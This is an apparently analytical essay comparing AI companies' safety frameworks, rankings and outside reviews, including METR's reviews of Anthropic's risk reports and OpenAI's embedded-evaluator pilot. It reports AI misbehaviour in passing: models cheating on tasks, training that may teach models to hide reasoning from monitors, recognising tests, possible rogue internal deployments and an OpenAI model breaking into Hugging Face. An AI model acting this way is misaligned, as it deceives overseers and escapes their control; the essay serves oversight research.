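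The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of protection against theft. A company with such protection could still score zero, because it has some good reasons not to publish the details of its security.

### How much the frameworks promise

Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their promises, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much the companies had promised. Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

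Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent, for a framework that doesn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, for one that could not reasonably do better. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8.

These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. To find out what AI companies could manage now, the researchers combined the best scores that any of the twelve had achieved on each criterion. A company that matched them all would score 54 per cent. Even the leader could therefore improve its framework a great deal by copying its rivals, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

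Some of the lowest scores were for the scope of testing. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 per cent for having a way to find unknown kinds of danger. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left particular dangers out. This is a serious gap, because a company that tests only for the dangers on its list won't discover that the list is incomplete.

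The order of the top two companies depends on how much weight each part of the score gets. SaferAI gave its four parts equal weight. The last row below shows what would happen if identification and analysis counted for 30 per cent each, and treatment (the protections themselves) and governance for 20 per cent each:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26 | 32 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21 | 28 |
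| Treating risks | 41 | 38 |
| Governance | 49 | 35 |
| Average with equal weights | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Average with weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20 | 32.1 | 32.6 |

OpenAI would rank first under the new weights, which are no less reasonable than the old ones, even though neither company would have changed its framework.

Rankings depend even more on what the scorers choose to read. In this study, Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20. But AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered material such as published research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Both rankings could be right, because writing a firm framework is different from doing a lot of safety work.

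The researchers acknowledge other limits. They scored whether a framework contains a process, not how good it is, so a company could score well for setting a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored.

### Missing and late system cards

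If a model has no system card, outsiders have very little to compare with the promises in the company's framework.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. A card followed about six weeks later. Stelling and colleagues, who record no explanation from the company, also noticed something more worrying. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. When xAI published the final framework in August, those thresholds were gone.

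Google and OpenAI explained two omissions from the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card only in April, after telling the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's explanation is better than Google's, since a full report on every minor model would waste a lot of time. Google's is weak because people could already use the "experimental" model. But both companies avoided publishing a card by deciding what kind of model they had released. They use the same discretion to decide which models need a full round of tests, and a reader without a card can't check whether they used it sensibly.

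*Audit Cards* (Staufer et al., 2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Without such details, readers can't tell whether an evaluation was thorough or cursory. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than usual in this respect, because it describes METR's access to the model and OpenAI's right to approve the text.

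### The AI Safety Index

The best-known ranking is the *AI Safety Index*, whose fourth edition was published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It ranks nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public sources and from a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded each company in the domains that matched their expertise. The experts could decide for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score:

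| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C |

Meta came fourth with 1.32, followed by the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

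The Future of Life Institute describes its grading scale in two ways, which makes the grades easy to misread. Its web page lists only whole grades, from 4 for an A down to 0 for an F. The full report also uses pluses and minuses, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 2.7 for a B- and 2.3 for a C+. Only the full report's version fits the published results.

The institute also seems to round down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so rounding to the nearest grade would have raised both. The headline that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on the rounding rule. The full report's text also gives OpenAI a C+ at one point, where the table has a C, and puts the highest grade for existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI) at C-, where the table has a D+. The numerical scores avoid most of this confusion.

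The appendix may be more useful than the grades, because it compares what the companies reported about the same kind of test. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described their tests and explained where the model stood under their frameworks. xAI gave results but did not state a level of risk. Z.ai gave no details of its tests, and the Future of Life Institute found nothing on the subject from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

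The appendix also records whether each company released the version that it had tested. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, but it described the changes. Readers can therefore ask whether those changes mattered, which they would have no reason to do if a company didn't report which version it tested.

Comparisons like this can still get details wrong. According to the Index, no company ran uplift trials on the models it covers. But under Google DeepMind, the appendix lists preliminary results from a laboratory trial, taken from the company's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly older than the model the Index covers. Whether Google DeepMind deserves credit depends on how different the two models are, and a yes-or-no indicator can't show that.

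The Index is also several months old, which is a long time in this field. The experts looked at models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The institute's staff finished collecting evidence before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and before Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Does Anthropic lead?

In its policy, Anthropic forecasts that it will "broadly" lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI. The Index supports this better than any other comparison. Anthropic ranks first overall and, according to the institute, in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a wider range of evaluations and worked with a more varied group of outside testers.

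Unlike the result of SaferAI's study, the institute's result doesn't depend much on the weights. The institute doesn't publish its six domain scores, but they add up to about 15.96 for Anthropic and 13.68 for OpenAI, a gap of 2.28. Both companies got a C+ for risk assessment, so OpenAI can't be more than about 0.4 points ahead there. If it is 0.4 ahead, Anthropic must be ahead by a total of 2.68 in the other five domains, an average of 0.536 in each.

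Now let risk assessment have a weight of *w* and share the rest equally among the other domains. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if

0.4*w* > 0.536(1 − *w*), so *w* > 0.57

Risk assessment has a weight of one sixth in the Index. That weight would have to more than triple for OpenAI to come first, and increase even more if OpenAI's advantage is smaller than 0.4.

The two companies have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, so somebody who cared only about those domains could reasonably come to a different conclusion. Risk assessment is also the domain closest to what developers test before release. The Index therefore supports the claim that Anthropic has the best published record overall, but not that it does the best testing.

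Anthropic also came first in the SaferAI study, but this is not independent confirmation of the institute's result, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. Wang and colleagues, who worked separately, put OpenAI first by a single point. All three comparisons rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves, so they would share any error this causes.

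The top-ranked developer can also be far from safe enough. Anthropic shares the highest grade for existential safety, a D+. Its framework ranked first in SaferAI's study with about a third of the available marks. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes.

A company's lead in a safety ranking can change because a competitor's score changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, gave Anthropic 2.64 and OpenAI 2.10. A year later Anthropic's score had hardly changed, but its lead had fallen from 0.54 to 0.38 because OpenAI's score had risen. If both sets of scores are accurate, the change is good for the public, even though it weakens Anthropic's claim to be ahead. If OpenAI had instead got much worse, Anthropic could have claimed a bigger lead even though the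 industry had become more dangerous.

The experts harshly criticized the direction of the leading companies, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, which shows that a company can rank first despite weakening or dropping its pledges.

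### Matching rivals "as far as we can tell"

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the rewrite of February 2026 as the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic now makes some of its promises depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises to do |
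|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay its work as needed for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk in its own highly capable models, and delay its work until it can |
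| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying anything |

"Highly capable" means a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The company has judged that its released models are below that threshold, so for now only the promise in the last row is likely to matter.

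Anthropic says it made the change because one company can't make the whole industry safe. It argues that if it paused to improve its protections while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful developer could leave the world worse off if the others advanced without taking more care.

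Anthropic's promise to match competitors applies only if every relevant competitor has strong protections, so a single competitor without them releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but this commits it to very little.

Promises to match each other also don't raise a low standard. If five companies have poor protections and each promises to match the other four, none has to improve until another does. Under Anthropic's policy, the rest of the industry's progress then matters only if the new protection is cheap enough to copy or if every relevant competitor has a strong case for safety.

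Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections only "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts", and it admits that it will often lack the information to decide whether one of the three situations applies.

Anthropic should have quite good information about some of its rivals' protections. It can attack a rival's public model to see how well the filters hold up, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan did, and it can read the rival's framework and system cards. It probably also learns some things privately. Wang and colleagues found evidence that nine of the sixteen companies shared safety information with other companies. Seven got credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, usually the Frontier Model Forum.

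Anthropic will know much less about how a competitor guards its weights, monitors its staff's use of unreleased models or responds when a model misbehaves. Companies publish little about these practices, and they can choose what to leave out when they describe them privately to a rival. Yet Anthropic would have to judge a competitor's "overall risk reduction posture", which depends on all of these.

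All three promises take effect only when Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, so it has to do less when it knows less about them. A company that wanted to do less would have no reason to find out more, although Anthropic does promise its best efforts to assess its rivals' protections when it has to match them.

Anthropic could make these promises easier to check by publishing what it believes about its competitors and why. Its policy requires a risk report to include a comparison with competitors only when AI risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose risks anyway. Otherwise, outsiders may never learn that Anthropic considered a rival's protection and decided not to copy it.

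### Do scorecards measure safety or openness?

One objection to these comparisons is that they reward companies for publishing things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributed the gap between the best and worst companies in the previous edition of the Index partly to limited disclosure. The current edition has a separate domain for information sharing, which includes whether the company answered the institute's own survey. xAI didn't answer this year, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering may explain some of the fall, though the experts also criticised xAI's weak testing and the real harms caused by its products.

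Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without telling anybody. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company had met each indicator for protecting weights, which suggests that the others could disclose more without making their weights easier to steal.

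The reply is right that companies should get credit only for practices that researchers can see. Otherwise, every company would do best by keeping quiet and asking for the benefit of the doubt. Even so, the score measures disclosure rather than safety. A zero should count against a company that asks the public to trust its security, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the security is bad.

Researchers could make this clearer by publishing a range. Suppose a company has shown that it meets 15 of 30 indicators and has clearly failed 5, but there isn't enough public information to judge the other 10. A single score of 50 per cent counts those 10 as failures. A range from 50 to 83 per cent would show readers how much the score depends on what the company hasn't disclosed, and the company could narrow the range at any time by disclosing more.

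Disclosing more can also lower a company's score if experts object to what it discloses. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external tests related to its internal use of models. It said that external testers had finished only after staff had used the models widely for a period. The experts criticised OpenAI for this, although its rivals, which did not disclose this information, may do the same or worse.

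The experts' own priorities may also affect the rankings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully.

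This bias probably affects how harsh the grades are more than who comes first. If the institute dropped the existential safety domain, Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9 (a B-) and OpenAI's to between 2.4 and 2.5 (a C+), with Google DeepMind still third. Dropping information sharing instead would lower all three scores but leave the order the same. Neither change would remove the experts' influence or the advantage of openness from the other domains, but the order of the top three doesn't seem to depend on the two most disputed domains.

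Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Its customers can decide how to adapt a model and add the safety controls they need, and anyone can examine the model. This objection is partly fair, because outsiders can test such a model without the developer's permission, so they can learn more about it than about a closed model when the developer publishes little. But a developer can't take back published weights, so testing for dangerous abilities before release matters more. The Index found no published account of such tests for biological or chemical weapons on Mistral Large 3.

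Document comparisons will become less useful if companies publish less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that frontier developers were already disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported. A company's score could fall because it had become more careless or only because it had become more secretive. The Future of Life Institute can't tell which, because it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

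## What reviewers with confidential access found

Some companies show outside reviewers part of the confidential evidence behind what they publish. METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments with this kind of access, and in early 2026 it examined the internal use of AI at four companies. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations carry out assessments from inside the company.

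In return for access, reviewers promise to keep the company's secrets, so the public often learns their conclusions without seeing all their reasons. Readers still have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, and how much they gain from that depends on what the reviewer saw and was free to publish.

### What the company hands over

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows the process most clearly. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of this argument, a draft critique by one of its teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. A small group at METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

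METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, and anyone monitoring that reasoning would then miss them.

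Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic seems not to have known this until METR asked, and neither an outside tester with API access nor a reader of the published report could have discovered it.

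This is probably the best argument for confidential review, but the review worked because Anthropic looked into the question honestly. A reviewer who reads the company's documents and questions its staff is much more likely to catch an honest mistake than a lie. METR had less success when it tried to check the company's answers independently. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the completed checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models.

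### What stays hidden

Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its reasons for redacting a risk report. It promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers read the redacted text and comment on whether the stated reasons are right, whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redacted text matters to any of their disagreements with the company.

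Anthropic redacted five passages in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) accepted all five redactions but disagreed with some of the labels Anthropic gave them. Anthropic had withheld one passage to protect intellectual property, but METR thought it contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

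This check is useful because a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or a bad result. However, it covers only what the company wrote in the report and then removed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research in May, it had no specific redactions to judge. But the case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

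### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic must get a risk report externally reviewed only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the company's threshold for automating AI research, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the redactions would prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether they agree with it. Any of four parties can decide that a report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the board.

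Anthropic has judged its released models to be below the research threshold, so they do not trigger the requirement. The requirement also depends on whether a report is redacted. If Anthropic's report on a highly capable model summarised the key evidence without redacting anything, as its February case on automated research did, Anthropic could still argue that the requirement did not apply.

The Trust can get around both conditions. Since version 3.2 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted on 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of all or part of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. This power is valuable because Anthropic's executives don't control it. But the Trust can ask for a private review, whose findings the public might never see. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 risk report when *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz,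 2026) recommended that it request one for at least the next report.

Reviewers need significant expertise in testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people must also have no close personal relationship with anyone at the company, which Anthropic defines as a family tie, a romance or a shared home. Anthropic also wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them.

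The timetable limits what a review can achieve. Anthropic's executives approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so a review can appear 37 days after the board receives the report. Anthropic wants to move towards completing reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but does not yet require it.

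In practice, reviews have sometimes taken longer. Anthropic shared its evidence on automated research with METR on 6 March 2026, and METR published its findings 63 days later. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that existed by then.

Anthropic's policy lets reviewers publish whatever they like as long as they keep confidential information secret. But METR's agreements for its two reviews in 2026 gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, and it wants to remove the veto in future. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had blocked one, outsiders would at least have noticed that it never appeared.

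### The case on automated research

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. If AI could do the work of a company's researchers, technology might advance too quickly for governments and safety teams to keep up. The argument had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was not close to fully automating AI research.
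2. AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, so the model could not automate those either.
3. A model that could not fully automate research posed little risk of this kind.

Anthropic's automated tests gave only weak support to the first step. Opus 4.6 got full or nearly full marks on most of one internal set of research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked whether its models were improving faster than before. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

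The remaining evidence was the opinions of 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. It reported that none of them believed it could.

Three of the 16 had initially thought it was likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought that this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no.

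One answer out of 16 would not change the overall picture, but METR had already repeated the mistake in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It corrected this only after Anthropic gave it more information. A reviewer with confidential access can repeat a company's error and make readers more likely to believe it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies more serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40 per cent chance, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the standard. But a 40 per cent chance is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such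 as "less than 1 per cent", or letting staff write in a percentage.

The survey's wording may also have made staff a little more likely to give reassuring answers, because it indicated which answer the company expected. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling Anthropic's next safety level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

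Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given alarming answers, which is a problem even if the conversations put no pressure on them. Some of the other 11 could also have misunderstood the question, by imagining a harder threshold than the one Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them. Because Anthropic checked only the alarming answers, any corrections would make the overall result less alarming. METR had no particular reason to think that the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

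METR counted the small sample as a minor weakness. Even if all 16 had said no from the start, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes would be about 17 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 0.17). A larger survey would give a better estimate of what Anthropic's staff believe, but they could still all be wrong for the same reason. METR's earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that staff who had barely used a model could judge the most that anyone might get out of it.

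### Where the argument falls short

Even a perfect survey would not have fixed the problems with the other two steps. Anthropic gave no real argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was likely but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in several fields.

METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it. Models could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic's own survey gives some reason to take this seriously. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had made them 30 to 700 per cent more productive, with a median estimate of 100 per cent. These are rough guesses, and doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

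METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately given it more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough. METR also had the results of its own tests and knew that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

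Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A company that always relied on such evidence would have to release each model before it knew whether doing so was safe.

Anthropic might reply that its staff knew far more than they wrote down. People who work with a model every day can see that it loses track of long projects, even if they can't express this as a test score. In the survey, staff said the model could not manage an ambiguous task lasting a week. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't justify leaving what staff knew out of a report that was supposed to let other people check the reasoning.

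### Agreement on weaker grounds

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, but its opinion of the evidence got worse:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and models | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Days from the start to METR's finished review | 69 | 21 | 52 |
| METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
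| METR's view of the evidence | Good enough to support the conclusion | Weak in several places | Inadequate |
| Changes during Anthropic's publication review | None | One minor point reworded | None |

In October, METR found the evidence for the most important parts of the argument rigorous enough. METR worried that Opus 4 could recognise a test without writing that it had, but thought the model was too limited for this to matter much.

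By March, METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that evaluation awareness weakened the company's alignment tests, many of which used artificial scenarios that a model could probably recognise as tests. It had also seen bad behaviour that made it suspect Anthropic was missing similar problems. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

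METR's other disagreement was about the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic's main evidence for those limits was the same survey of 16 employees, and METR recommended a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous abilities. In a milder version of its May verdict, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in Anthropic's conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

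Anthropic told METR confidentially that one of its own sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out sabotage, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected errors.

The reviews covered different risks, so the table doesn't prove that Anthropic had become less careful. More likely, the models had improved. It was fairly easy to argue that Opus 4 was too unreliable to do much damage, because it often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. Once a model gets full marks on the tests that used to reveal its limits, the company needs a different kind of argument, and Anthropic did not have a very good one in early 2026.

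METR also changed how it reported the problems it found. Anthropic revised its 2025 report in response to METR's comments, and METR then published a review of the revised version. An earlier draft of that review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed three significant and nine minor. In 2026, METR published two reviews of each report, one of the version Anthropic had originally shared and another that took account of revisions, and recommended reading the first. This is better for readers, because a company should get credit for correcting its mistakes after a review, but the public should also know what the company would have said without the reviewer.

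METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February risk report, saying that it lacked expertise in those areas and in cybersecurity. SecureBio has reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report, which helps fill this gap. But when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it disclosed no outside assessment of its conclusions about biological and chemical weapons, even though those conclusions depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts.

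### Four companies at once

All three of these reviews began with an argument Anthropic had written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, instead presents METR's own assessment of four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly their models were improving.

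METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could publish, and METR wrote a public report about all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had more editorial freedom than under its earlier agreements with companies. In June, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

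METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. In separate work inside Anthropic, METR (2026) found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents but thought that defeating the monitoring would have been very hard for models at the time.

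The companies still had considerable control, because each could leave unannounced until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR named the four that took part, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and then dropped out. A company would be most tempted to leave after METR had found something embarrassing, so the companies that stay until the end may look better than the full group that started.

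Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was subjective, and that the companies had removed several interesting details without any note in the text.

METR was unusually frank that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had affected how it designed the exercise, including the option to leave silently. It also said it had been fairly selective about which redactions to challenge, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

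Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing, but a reviewer with less to lose might have kept investigating until the claim was either solid or clearly false. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid a serious danger. Still, its admission suggests that readers should trust the report's main findings more than anything they infer from what it leaves out about a particular company.

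METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. But it also makes the report little help in judging any company's claim to lead the industry in safety, even though METR saw confidential evidence from four of the main candidates.

### Inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outside testers needed to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo wrote that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, such as how widely it monitors its models, as on the models themselves.

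Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November is more modest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the company's controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning could notice it.

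Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has six weeks on site at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will assess how well the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is a good use of confidential access, because a flawed internal test could give misleading results for every model OpenAI runs it on. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

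Six weeks is about three times the ten business days METR had with some of Anthropic's models before release. But access may matter more than time. An employee who notices something odd in one team's records can usually ask another team about it, but an assessor with a fixed scope may have to ask for permission first, and the company learns from the request what the assessor has found.

OpenAI's published protocols for the pilot address these practical problems. They cover how the assessors and the company agree on the scope and revise it, the secure environment in which assessors work, how the two sides resolve disputes, and conversations with employees. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and cool-off periods normally limit how soon somebody can move between a reviewer and the company it reviewed. These periods are sensible because people who hope to work at OpenAI soon have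 a reason to avoid displeasing it.

The protocols also include disclosure periods, which delay publication. Such delays are standard practice for security flaws because they usually give a company time to fix a problem before outsiders can exploit it. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that the company's tests are unreliable, because nobody could use that finding in an attack. Long delays would also make findings less useful. With a 60-day delay, for example, a finding about Claude Opus 5.5 made on the day of its release would have become public after Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2.

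NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. But he agreed that the pilot did not meet the pledge of employee-level access, and hoped OpenAI would use it as a step towards the full commitment.

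The pilot's scope is already disputed. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. If so, a statement in the spring that Apollo had found no evidence of subversion would mean much less than it seemed to.

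Apollo could complain in public because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This right barely compromises OpenAI's confidentiality, and it helps readers a great deal because a reviewer who can't publish a finding can at least tell them if it was denied access.

### Do reviewers need the companies more?

A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is largely true. If a company stops working with METR, it loses some credibility but can invite another evaluator, while METR loses access to models and records it can't get elsewhere.

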